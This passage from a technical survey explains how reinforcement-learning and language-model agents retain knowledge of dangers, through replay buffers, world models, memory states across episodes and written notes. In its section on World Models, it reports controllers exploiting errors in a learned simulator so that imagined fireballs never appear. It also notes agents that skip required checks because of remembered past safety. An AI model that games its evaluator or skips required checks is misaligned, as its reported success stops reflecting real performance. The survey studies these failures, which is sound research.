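p_t = c_0 × c_1 × … × c_{t−1}

Here c is the continuation head's probability at each step. Since p_t leaves out c_t itself, a reward on the final step still counts. The rule then adds up the rewards that the rollout actually collects:

realized = Σ γ^t p_t r_t, for t from 0 to H − 1

score = 10 × 1[realized > 0.3] + realized + γ^H p_H V(s_H)

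H is the length of the rollout and V is the critic. The first term adds 10 points to the score of any rollout that collects more than 0.3 in reward, so a successful rollout always ranks above one that only has a high value estimate from the critic. The last term is zero if the episode has already ended.

Three hypothetical rollouts show the difference. In the first, the agent reaches the goal at step 8 and receives a reward of 0.9, and the critic happens to value the meaningless last state at 0. In the second, the agent enters the lava at step 4, and the critic values the last state at 0.95. In the third, the agent wanders safely and ends in a state worth 0.9.

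| Imagined rollout | Original score | Weighted by survival only | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0.88 | 0 | 10.88 |
| Enters the lava | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanders safely | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In Nijjer's offline test, grading with the corrected rule separated good rollouts from bad ones perfectly. The agents passed LavaGap in 95%, 100% and 67% of later evaluations, with average final scores of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.78, and they still passed the other three tasks. On lava alone, this did not improve on plain replay, which had scored about 0.94 without rehearsal.

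Nijjer also trained three agents on eight tasks, three of them lethal. Every agent passed all eight. Each scored about 0.94 on LavaGap, even after training on five later tasks, and between 0.79 and 0.87 on a harder lava level. This is good evidence that such agents can keep avoiding several kinds of lava for a long time, at least in small grid worlds and with a buffer that never discards anything.

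### When the buffer loses the old danger

Most agents discard old experience. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a world model can still predict something that has disappeared from the environment. The agent, a curiosity-driven Dreamer, moved around an empty arena. A magenta ball appeared after 500,000 steps and vanished after 1.5 million. The researchers then measured the model's prediction error on a set of test episodes. A rise in error would mean that the model was forgetting the ball.

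They found no sign of this when the agent kept its buffer. When they emptied the buffer as the ball vanished, the error rose sharply. The weights alone had not preserved the information, so the model needed continued training on old experience to remember the ball. A model could forget a guard who leaves the corridor in the same way, once the buffer has no record of him. But the ball was harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would go on avoiding a danger.

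The same study found that storing an event isn't enough to learn it quickly. With uniform sampling, the model still predicted the ball badly after the agent had seen it for tens of thousands of steps. Curious Replay, the method the researchers propose, is a form of prioritized replay in which the priority of step i is:

p_i = cβ^{v_i} + (|L_i| + ε)^α

The count v_i records how often training has used the step, and L_i is the model's error on it. With β = 0.7, the first term shrinks by 30% at each replay, so training uses new events many times early and returns later to those the model still predicts badly. Agents with this method began interacting with the ball more than six times sooner. They didn't forget it any faster after it vanished, presumably because the old steps were still in the buffer.

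*The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of deciding which experience to keep. In the first experiment, DreamerV2 trained on three MiniGrid tasks for 750,000 steps each, with a buffer that held two million steps. The agent lost some of its skill at DoorKey but otherwise forgot little. The buffer was 250,000 steps too small to hold the whole run. If the tasks came in the order the paper lists them, all the missing experience was from DoorKey, and the lava task came last, so no later task could have erased what the agent learned from it.

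Kessler and colleagues also tested agents on four harder tasks from MiniHack, which is based on NetHack, using a buffer that held only a quarter of the experience. An agent that kept the most recent steps forgot some of what it had learned on the early tasks. One that kept a random sample of its whole history, which they call Continual-Dreamer, forgot much less. A larger buffer also prevented forgetting, but agents that used it failed to learn the hardest new tasks.

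Storing a random sample of past steps no longer prevents forgetting if one task takes up most of the agent's history. In one experiment, an agent with memory for 400,000 steps spent 400,000 steps in one room and then 2.4 million crossing a river. It forgot the room about as badly as an agent that kept only recent steps. A random sample would have given the room about one-seventh of the memory, which evidently wasn't enough. An agent that meets the guard early and then plays elsewhere for six times as long could forget him for the same reason.

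In *ARROW*, Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) divided the buffer in two. One half kept the latest 262,000 observations, the other kept a random sample of the same size from the agent's whole history, and each training batch came from one of the halves at random. They compared this with an ordinary DreamerV3 with the same total capacity, on six Atari games in sequence. Scores were scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the score of an agent trained on only that game. At the end, the agents with the divided buffer averaged 0.55 over the six games, while ordinary DreamerV3 averaged about 0.

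The paper also reports forgetting of 0.115 for ARROW and 2.263 for DreamerV3. This nearly twentyfold difference overstates ARROW's advantage, because DreamerV3 had first learned some games far better than the comparison agent, so its scores could fall further. The figures were 0.264 and 0.893 with the games in reverse order, and 0.154 and 0.416 on variants of CoinRun, a platform game. ARROW retained more but learned new games more slowly.

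Alyahya and colleagues suggest that ARROW's buffer preserves the world model's accuracy, but they infer this from game scores and didn't test the model. DreamerV3's model and policy may well both have failed in this experiment, because each game lasted about 1.5 million observations and the ordinary buffer held only 524,000. A little over a third of the way into each new game, the buffer had nothing left from earlier ones. Nijjer's agents, by contrast, still had all their old experience when their policies failed. Alyahya and colleagues acknowledge that ARROW's buffer will also eventually lose old tasks if the agent keeps meeting new ones.

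### Models that forget where the agent no longer goes

A world model can forget even within a single task. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online*, trained an agent to find the shortest way through a small grid. At first it wandered everywhere, but as it improved it kept to a narrow path. A neural network that learned only from the latest experience began to make errors about places the agent had stopped visiting. An agent that has learned to go around the guard would also stop visiting his doorway.

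In this grid, the network models were nearly useless for planning unless the researchers retrained them on everything the agent had experienced. Retraining on a random sample of past experience worked better with larger samples, but took longer.

Their alternative needs no replay buffer. It turns each situation and action into a long list of fixed features, φ, most of them zero, and predicts the change in the situation, y, as a weighted sum of these features. Two running totals are enough to find the best weights:

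A = Σ φφᵀ, B = Σ φyᵀ, W = A⁻¹B

The agent adds each new step to A and B and can then discard the step. The weights W are the best fit to all its experience so far, as if it had kept every step and retrained from scratch. A single death therefore stays in the totals permanently. Only a few features are active at a time, so the agent can update just a small part of W at each step.

This model still depends on past experience, but it keeps a summary instead of a recording. The summary weights old and new experience equally, so the model adapts slowly when the world changes. If the guard killed the agent ten times and then left, two safe trips through the doorway would barely change the prediction. Liu and colleagues had not yet tried their method on images or on tasks with very many dimensions, so it isn't clear whether the method could learn to predict a guard from a game screen.

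A follow-up, *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), also drops the trained policy. At each step, the agent uses the model to search for a good sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and searches again. It kept its old skills while learning new ones and did better than agents that planned with deep networks. Such an agent can't lose its avoidance the way Nijjer's agents lost their skill at SimpleCrossing, because it has no actor to retrain. But someone has to give it a reward function for each task, and it will avoid the guard only if that function penalizes being shot.

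### Learning to dodge fireballs in an imagined game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy to avoid death in Take Cover, a ViZDoom level where monsters across the room throw fireballs at the player. The training took place entirely inside a learned model. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the level.

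The researchers first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each screen into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. A controller with only 1,088 weights then learned to survive in the game simulated by the second network. It was trained with an evolutionary method, which tries many versions and builds on the best. The controller played the real game only after this training.

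Random play lasts about 210 steps on average, so nearly all of the 10,000 recorded episodes must have ended in death. The controller learned from these deaths to dodge, without having died in the real game. It survived about 1,100 steps in the real level. This is fairly strong evidence that the model had captured how the fireballs behave, though the model often got the number of monsters wrong. The result isn't evidence of retention, because the model didn't train on anything else afterward.

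Some early controllers exploited errors in the world model by moving in ways that prevented its imagined monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controllers could read the model's internal memory, which made such movements easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the cheating by adding randomness. Their model predicts several possible futures with different probabilities, and a temperature setting controls how often it picks an unlikely one. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game.

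| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the time limit in the imagined game but did slightly worse than random play in the real one. At 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, because the model always produced the more likely future, in which they don't fire. The same model produced fireballs at higher temperatures, so its weights still contained them. A policy can therefore train in a model without ever encountering a danger that the model has learned. The best score in the real game came from training at 1.15, where the imagined game was harder than the real one. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference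 version of the paper, also reports that agents trained at higher temperatures generally do better in the normal game.

### What later work says about such errors

Researchers now call this model exploitation, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the agent in the fireball case as playing the model instead of the game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way around. The low-temperature model would rank a controller that ignores fireballs at least as high as one that dodges them, although the first soon dies in the real game.

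The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large set of policies, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or all policies do equally well in it. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety. But the theorem only shows that there is a pair of policies the model ranks in the wrong order, and training may never find that pair. For a looser definition of exploitation, the paper also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can safely plan.

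*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that random errors in predicted rewards don't bias a standard method of policy training if they average to zero. They only make its updates noisier, and more rollouts reduce the noise. If a model sometimes overestimates the penalty for meeting the guard and sometimes underestimates it by as much, the agent can still learn to avoid him. But if a model always predicts that monsters won't fire, the error is consistent, and more rollouts from the same model can't correct it.

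Short rollouts limit how far errors can build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when its agent swung up a jointed pendulum. The paper suggests the differences were small because the agent looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. It adds that comparing several models to see where they disagree can further reduce exploitation of model errors.

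Another remedy is to keep updating the model with data from the new policy. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, errors compound along the paths a policy chooses, and a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed policy visits. One robot-training system in the survey therefore feeds the updated policy's real attempts back into the model. Dreamer agents do something similar whenever they add new play to the buffer. If such an agent learned a trick for stopping fireballs that worked only in its model, it would try the trick in the real game, die, and add an example of the failure to the model's training data.

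## Agents that carry a memory state across episodes

A Dreamer agent learns from a death by training on it, which changes its weights, but an agent with a memory state can learn from a death while its weights stay fixed. At every step, its network combines what the agent sees with the network's internal activity, so the same view of the second doorway can lead to a different action if that activity has changed.

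The agent benefits only if its memory state survives the reset. If the state starts blank in every episode, Hiremath's theorem applies, and the guard kills the agent as often as before. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that several methods designed for fast adaptation use recurrent networks but clear their state between episodes.

Besides keeping its state, the network must have learned to record what killed it and to act on that record in the next episode. If training always clears the state at the reset, it never rewards the network for doing this.

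### How RL² works

In November 2016, two groups published nearly the same method for training this ability. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, chose that name because they use reinforcement learning to produce a network that itself does reinforcement learning. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, called it deep meta-reinforcement learning. Training repeats four steps:

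1. Draw a world at random from a large set, and clear the network's memory state.
2. Let the agent play an episode. At each step, the network receives the new state of the game, its own last action, the reward for it, and a flag for whether the episode has ended.
3. Return the agent to the start of the same world, but keep its memory state.
4. After n episodes, add up the reward from all of them, adjust the weights to raise this total, and draw a new world.

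Duan and colleagues call the n episodes in one world a trial. (Wang and colleagues use "episode" and "trial" the other way around.) If h is the memory state and θ stands for the weights, each step of play updates the state by

h_{t+1} = f_θ(h_t, s_{t+1}, a_t, r_t, d_t)

where d_t is the end-of-episode flag. Leaving out discounting, training looks for the weights that maximize

J(θ) = E[R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n]

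where R_k is the reward in episode k. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state. The weights stay the same throughout a trial, so any improvement from the first episode to the second has to come from h.

The network also needs feedback on its actions. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs in simple choice tasks, the agent did no better than chance. Without a reward input, a game agent could sometimes recognize its death from the screen, but not from the end flag alone.

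### Two enemy colors and ten lives

Suppose every world contains red and blue enemies. One color, chosen at random for each world, kills the agent on contact, and the other is harmless. The agent gets ten lives per world and has to touch one enemy in each life.

Without memory across lives, the agent has a 50% chance of dying each time, so it dies 5 times on average. With memory, it has to guess only once. If it survives the first touch, it stays with that color, and if it dies, it switches, so it dies 0.5 times on average.

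In the first life, the memory state is blank, and the agent happens to touch the red enemy. The network receives the picture of the red enemy, the action, a reward of −1 and the end flag, and these inputs change the memory state. The reset puts the agent back at the start but doesn't change the memory state. In the second life, the agent sees the same two enemies and touches the blue one. After ten lives, a new world begins with a blank state, and the agent must guess again. If an experimenter cleared the state after every life, expected deaths over the ten lives would rise from 0.5 to 5 without any change to the weights.

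Training can produce this behavior because no fixed preference for a color helps, so the agent can raise the total only by letting the first outcome affect its later choices. If red were deadly in 90% of the training worlds, an agent that always touched blue would average 1 death per world. Memory would then prevent only 0.9 deaths per world, compared with 4.5 when either color is equally likely to be deadly. The less the training worlds differ, the less the network gains from developing a memory.

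Adding up reward over the whole trial also changes how the agent treats risk. Suppose the agent scores 0 points for avoiding both enemies, 1 for touching the harmless one, and −2 for touching the deadly one. If it doesn't know which is which, a touch is worth −0.5 points on average, so an agent that maximizes its score in one life avoids both. Over ten lives, one such touch followed by nine touches of the harmless enemy is worth −0.5 + 9 = 8.5 points on average. An agent trained on the total therefore accepts an even chance of dying in its first life, because it can use what it learns in the other nine.

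Wang and colleagues observed this kind of sacrifice in a game where the agent chose five times from 11 options. One option paid 5 points, nine paid 1, and the last paid 0.55 on average but revealed which option paid 5. The agent learned to pick the informative option first, which earns 20.55 points on average, compared with 11 for trying the other options one by one.

They also tested an agent on a task very similar to the one with two colors, based on Harry Harlow's 1949 experiment with monkeys. In each trial, the agent saw two unfamiliar photographs, one worth 1 point and the other −1, and chose between them up to ten times while the photographs swapped sides at random. With frozen weights and photographs it had never seen in training, the agent always chose correctly from the second attempt on, whether or not its first guess was right. But only 43% of training runs with the best settings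 reached this level, and only 26% with a simpler network. So a suitable network whose state survives the reset can still fail to learn to use that state.

### How much of a world model this takes

In the two-color game, the memory state only has to hold "red" or "blue". The agent can avoid nearly every death without predicting how an enemy moves or what it will do next.

Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests that a memory state can support something closer to planning. The agent chose between two actions. The first led to room A 75% of the time and to room B otherwise, and the second did the reverse. One room usually paid a reward and the other rarely did, and the agent had to find out which in each trial. Suppose it takes the first action, lands in room B and finds a reward. An agent that only repeats rewarded actions will take the first action again, but one that has learned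 these probabilities will switch to the second, which leads to room B more often.

Wang and colleagues trained their agent with a method that uses no world model, yet it behaved as if it knew the layout. They acknowledge that other explanations fit its choices. The odds of reaching each room never changed, so the network could have learned a rule such as "after a reward in room B, take the second action". Changing the odds and telling the agent would be a better test.

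### Mazes and the Adaptive Agent

Duan and colleagues tested RL² in small 3D mazes, where the agent had to find a target twice in the same maze. In mazes it had not seen before, successful routes took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 91.7% of the mazes, the second route was no longer than the first. The researchers had trained the agent on two episodes per maze, and its routes got no shorter in further episodes, taking 42.6 to 43.9 steps. Sometimes the agent forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

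These figures come from the best of several training runs, and are evidence that the agent remembered its goal's location. Nothing in the mazes could kill the agent, but an agent could use the same ability to remember a place to avoid.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, used the method on a much larger scale. Their agent, AdA, played in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, many with hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. AdA kept its memory between attempts at a task and lost it when the task changed. The team trained it with one to six attempts per task and tested it with up to 13. It did better with more attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

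AdA's attempts ended only when time ran out, so it couldn't die. The closest thing to a hazard came in one task, where combining the wrong two objects made them disappear. With one or two attempts, AdA tried different combinations and sometimes reached a dead end. By the last of eight attempts, it did nearly as well as an agent with extra training on the test tasks.

AdA had a learned model that predicted up to four steps ahead but, like MuZero's, it predicted only rewards, values and action choices. AdA's quick adaptation is therefore weak evidence that it could predict what the objects would do.

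### Language models that learn from repeated attempts

Researchers now often call this kind of learning in-context reinforcement learning, because a transformer keeps the record of earlier episodes in its context. Some have recently trained language models to do it.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on series of three attempts at the same problem, a method they call LaMer. One of their tests was Minesweeper, where the player must uncover every safe square without clicking on a mine. Each attempt started from the same position, so an agent could use what it had already learned about the board. The table compares LaMer with the best agent trained on separate attempts. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

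| Agent | Solved within one attempt | Within two | Within three | Second attempt succeeds after a failure | Third succeeds after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% | 40% | 24% |
| Trained on separate attempts | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% | 6% | 0.4% |

The agent trained on separate attempts almost never recovered from a failure, while LaMer often did. But LaMer's later successes don't prove that it learned from its failures. If all boards were equally hard and an agent without memory had a 0.441 chance of solving each one on any attempt, it would solve 69% within two attempts and 83% within three, more than LaMer did. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer varies its play more than the other agent, which could explain much of its advantage. They also found that the contents of memory matter, since LaMer solved 69.5% of boards within three attempts when it kept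 only a record of its play and 80.5% when it kept only its written reflections.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a better measure, the success rate in each episode separately. An agent without memory should do equally well in its first and third episodes, however much it varies its play. Lin and colleagues trained a language model on five games, including Minesweeper, and tested it on two others. The model's only memory was the raw transcript of its earlier episodes. Its success rate rose with each episode in both new games, which is good evidence that it used the transcript.

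| Success rate in the third episode | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Trained on single episodes | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Trained on series of three episodes | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In Mastermind, where the player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess, training on single episodes made the model slightly worse. The agent trained on series of episodes explored more after a failure, visiting an average of 4.69 new places in its second episode, compared with 4.11 for the agent trained on single episodes and 1.64 for the untrained model. The model's context could hold only about 32,000 tokens (pieces of text), so Lin and colleagues limited each series to three episodes. With ten lives, such an agent might lose the record of its first death before it reached its last life.

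### Avoiding obstacles the agent cannot see

In a few experiments, the agent has to learn about something harmful. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a transformer that was trained on randomly generated problems and then tested, with its weights fixed, on a 3 × 3 grid with a cliff in the center. Entering the cliff lost the agent 1 point and sent it back to the start. After 100 updates within its context, it reached the goal in all 32 test episodes, taking an average of 4.56 steps when the best possible average was 4.50. Its results matched those of SARSA to two decimal places. So a network with fixed weights can make the same corrections to its value estimates that other agents make by changing a table or their weights.

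*Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) suggests that such learning can be very fast. In new grid worlds without randomness, its model found the best policy from a handful of past episodes, far fewer than Q-learning needed.

Moeini and colleagues studied obstacles more directly. In one of their environments, the agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles and takes 1 point of damage each time it hits one. The agent sees only its own position, so it can learn where the obstacles are only by hitting them. The obstacles lay mostly near the center during training but mostly near the edges in the tests, so the agent couldn't succeed by repeating routes from its training.

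Their method, SCARED, gives the agent a damage budget δ for each episode. If G_k is the reward in episode k and C_k the damage, the agent learns to maximize

Σ G_k − λ Σ max(0, C_k − δ)

With a budget of 3, an episode with 5 points of damage brings a penalty of 2λ, and a later episode with only 1 point doesn't cancel it. In the tests, SCARED got more reward and took less damage as its record of past episodes grew, although its weights stayed fixed. Two methods that kept updating their weights during the tests, but didn't use past episodes to choose actions, didn't learn to avoid damage this way.

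This is fairly direct evidence that an agent can carry knowledge of a hazard from one episode to the next in its memory state, though the collisions cause damage rather than ending the episode. The same agent took more risks when the researchers raised its budget, so two agents that remember the obstacles equally well may hit them at different rates.

A follow-up, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, adds a check before each action. A separate network estimates the future damage Q_C that an action will lead to, given the agent's history, and compares it with the remaining budget B. When the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, the method multiplies the probability of each one by

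exp(−max(0, Q_C − B))

and rescales the results to add up to 1. With 2 points of budget left, an action with an expected damage of 3 keeps 37% of its original weight, and one with an expected damage of 5 keeps only 5%. After a few episodes, the new agent earned more than SCARED in four of five environments and took no more damage in any of them.

Kwon and colleagues' agent also contains a small world model, which learns to predict the next situation. The researchers use it only to shape the network during training and for mathematical analysis. To avoid obstacles, the agent relies on the damage estimate, a kind of stored value, rather than on the world model.

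### A new arena after every death

In some environments, memories of places become useless when the agent dies. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) built ForageWorld at Harvard to study how agents search for food. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and escape predators on a grid of 96 × 96 squares. When it starves or a predator kills it, it starts again in an entirely new arena.

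A predator is as dangerous in the new arena as it was in the old one. If many deaths have trained the agent's weights to make it flee from predators on sight, it can do so from the first step. A memory that a predator was hunting north of the lake no longer helps, even if the reset preserves the memory state, and it could keep the agent away from food. In the two-color game, the weights likewise hold the rule that one color is deadly, while the memory state holds which color that is in the current world.

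Within a single life, the ForageWorld agents used their memory extensively. At first they walked in loops from their starting point and back, each in a new direction. Later they mostly walked straight between food patches they had already found, preferring patches they had visited recently or that had provided more food. Agents without memory didn't survive long. This result doesn't show how much memory helped with predators in particular, because agents also die if they can't find their way back to food.

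Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained a probe that predicted the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal activity. They interpret this as a sign of planning, although the agent had no world model and no planning objective. Its only extra training task was to track its current position. But an agent that has settled on a food patch follows a fairly predictable path, so the probe could succeed even if the activity encoded only the destination.

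Their design can't show whether an agent remembers where it died, because the agent never returns there. An experimenter could find out by restarting some agents in the same arena and others in a new one, all with their memory state intact. Any advantage in the old arena would come from memories of places. Clearing the agents' memory and placing them in a new arena would show how well they avoid predators using only what is stored in their weights.

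### When the danger has moved

An old memory can become harmful even within one world. Suppose the deadly color in the two-color game switches after the fifth life. An agent that never revises its first conclusion averages 0.5 deaths before the switch and then dies in all five remaining lives, for an average of 5.5 deaths in total. An agent with no memory averages only 5. An agent that revises its conclusion after each death averages 1.5, with 0.5 before the switch and one just after it.

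Revising after every death isn't always best, though. If usually harmless enemies also killed the agent now and then, an agent that revised after every death would often switch to the deadly color by mistake. How quickly an agent should revise depends on how quickly the world changes, and an agent with a memory state can adjust its speed to match. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on choices whose payoffs changed slowly in some trials and quickly in others. With its weights fixed, the agent revised its choices faster when payoffs changed quickly, and it did better than a standard learning rule with the best single learning rate.

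The opposite mistake is to trust an old memory that something is safe. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared ways for language-model agents to learn after deployment. Keeping past experience in context reduced repeated exploration but could lead agents to skip checks the current task required. An agent that has walked through the second doorway safely many times might likewise stop checking for a guard.

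Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested which kinds of memory are best at replacing old information. In their Endless T-Maze, the agent walks through a series of corridors. A signal at the start of each corridor indicates whether to turn left or right at the end, and the previous signal no longer applies. The agent has to remember the current signal and, if there is more than one corridor, replace it with the next one.

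They compared a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, with a transformer called GTrXL and two designs with more structured memory, FFM and SHM. The table shows the share of mazes completed, averaged over ten training runs.

| Corridors | LSTM | GTrXL | FFM | SHM | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 10 steps long | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Ten, each 10 steps long | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
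| One, 1 to 10 steps long | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Three, each 1 to 10 steps long | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Ten, each 1 to 10 steps long | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LSTM updated its memory best, and it was the only design that coped with several corridors of varying length. FFM did well when all corridors had the same length but failed when the lengths varied. Its memories fade over time by a fixed rule, which may work only when new signals arrive on a regular schedule. An LSTM can decide at each step what to discard:

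c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t

Here c is the stored memory and g_t is new information. The network computes the gates f_t and i_t, which lie between 0 and 1, from its current input and recent activity. The network can set f_t close to 0 to erase the old signal when a new one appears, and keep f_t close to 1 between signals.

Shchendrigin and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the LSTM with a plain recurrent network, which has no gates, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has fewer gates than the LSTM. The plain network succeeded in only a few settings. The GRU did better but adapted less well than the LSTM to corridors of a new length. The results support the idea that learned forgetting helps, though the three networks also differ in other ways.

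GTrXL's low scores are weaker evidence about replacing memories, because it did no better than chance even with a single corridor, where there was nothing to replace. It completed three corridors 16% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing at every junction. The researchers suspect that it learns poorly when rewards are rare. DeepMind's team found the reverse ranking in its work on AdA, with a transformer adapting best and a plain recurrent network worst, but it trained on a far larger scale and with help from an already trained agent.

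In a harder test, Color-Cubes, the agent has to reach cubes of particular colors on a 5 × 5 grid while the other cubes sometimes jump to new positions. With three cubes and three targets in a row, every design scored zero. An agent tracking several moving guards faces a similar problem, because it must update its memory of one guard without losing the others. But the failures may not all be due to memory, since even with one cube and one target, the LSTM succeeded only 52% of the time, while the other three memory designs succeeded every time.

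## Language model agents that keep notes between attempts

Lin and colleagues' language model could use earlier episodes only while the transcripts fit in its context. Other agents start every attempt with an empty context. Their weights stay fixed and the game restarts, so only what they saved to a file carries over. The file may contain a written warning, a list of commands, a small program, or a searchable record of past events.

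Most of these agents work in a cycle. The agent plays until it dies, wins or runs out of steps. A language model, sometimes the one that played, then reads the log of the attempt and edits the agent's notes file. The next attempt begins with the edited file in the agent's instructions or in a folder it can open. If the model's weights and the game stay the same, any real improvement must come from these edits.

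### What the model knew before it died

A language model may have been trained on text about a game before it plays it. Zork I, in which the player explores an underground empire by typing commands, is more than 40 years old, and walkthroughs are easy to find online. An agent that fetches a lantern before going underground may be following a walkthrough or drawing on general knowledge that cellars are dark.

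In *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 already knew the solutions to nine text adventures by having it play them without any memory of earlier attempts. It scored 0 in Zork I and 30 out of 360 in Detective, and they concluded that it didn't know the solutions, at least when prompted this way.

Newer models start with higher scores. In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 8.5 points in Zork I for Gemini 2.5 Flash without memory. In *META-TTL*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 39.8 for Gemini 3 Flash, which is more than the 32.6 that Shi and colleagues list for DRRN, an agent trained on the game with reinforcement learning. The set-ups differ, and the score alone doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Flash remembers Zork or just reasons better.

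A fair test of the notes is to give the same model the same number of attempts with and without them. A more specific test is to delete a single note and check whether the agent repeats the mistake that note described.

### Reflections inside a search

Shi and colleagues built MC-DML, an agent that plays text adventures using tree search. Before each move, it runs 50 simulations for every available command. Each simulation runs in the game itself from the current position, then restores that position, so the search doesn't depend on a learned world model. When a simulation ends in death, GPT-3.5 writes one sentence of advice based on what happened, which becomes part of its input in later simulations.

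Within a simulation, the search picks the command a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C · P(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average reward that has followed the command so far. N(s) is the number of visits to the situation, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the command there, and C is a constant. P(a) is the probability GPT-3.5 assigns to the command, given the recent events and its own advice. The advice therefore influences only what the search explores, and the agent chooses its real move using Q.

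In one Zork I position, for example, opening a trapdoor earns points at once but leads to death in the dark, while picking up the lantern earns nothing at first. Without the advice, the search valued the trapdoor at 13.02 and the lantern at 12.66, so the agent opened the trapdoor. With advice like "ensure you have a light source before entering dark areas", the search used 252 of its 350 simulations on the lantern and valued it at 14.26, against 4.41 for the trapdoor. The knowledge that lamps help in the dark was presumably already in GPT-3.5, so the deaths mainly prompted the model to use it.

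Shi and colleagues also compared whole games with and without these reflections:

| Game | Maximum score | With reflections | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 350 | 48.7 | 38.3 |
| Deephome | 300 | 67.0 | 62.7 |
| Detective | 360 | 346.7 | 326.7 |
| Ztuu | 100 | 23.7 | 20.7 |

Reflections helped in all four games, most of all in Zork I, where they raised the score by 27%. Each figure averages only three runs, so the smaller gains are less certain.

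MC-DML keeps at most three of these reflections for each position from which it starts a search, and they guide only simulations from that position. Once the agent has moved, the next search collects its own. In the same study, a plain GPT-3.5 agent reflected after each complete game and then started over. It scored 5 instead of 0 in Zork I and Ztuu and did no better in the other seven games. So a written reflection can help an agent that immediately retries the same position, but MC-DML provides little evidence about notes carried into a whole new attempt.

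### Fifty attempts at the same adventure

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, introduced a benchmark for this longer kind of memory. An agent plays the same text adventure 50 times in a row, with up to 110 commands per attempt, and the game always restarts from an identical state. The six games come from Jericho, a collection that researchers use to test agents. If R(k) is the score in attempt k and R_max is the highest possible score, the benchmark rates the agent by the area under its learning curve:

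AUC = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(50)] / (50 × R_max)

An agent that earns a tenth of the points in every attempt gets 0.1, while one that improves steadily from zero to a perfect score gets 0.5.

The researchers' own agent, EvoTest, uses a second language model to revise the first between attempts. The second model can rewrite the instructions, record which actions earned points and which led nowhere, change settings such as how randomly the agent acts, and edit the code that decides when to consult these records. EvoTest then chooses between the previous version of the agent and several revised ones. It favors versions with a high average score but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

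The table compares it with three alternatives. The first is an agent that keeps nothing between attempts. The second, Reflexion, writes a critique of each attempt and reads its critiques before the next. The third, GRPO, updates the model's weights after each attempt. GRPO used Qwen3-32B, while the others used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| AUC over 50 attempts | Detective | Library | Zork I | Zork III | Balances | Temple |
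|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
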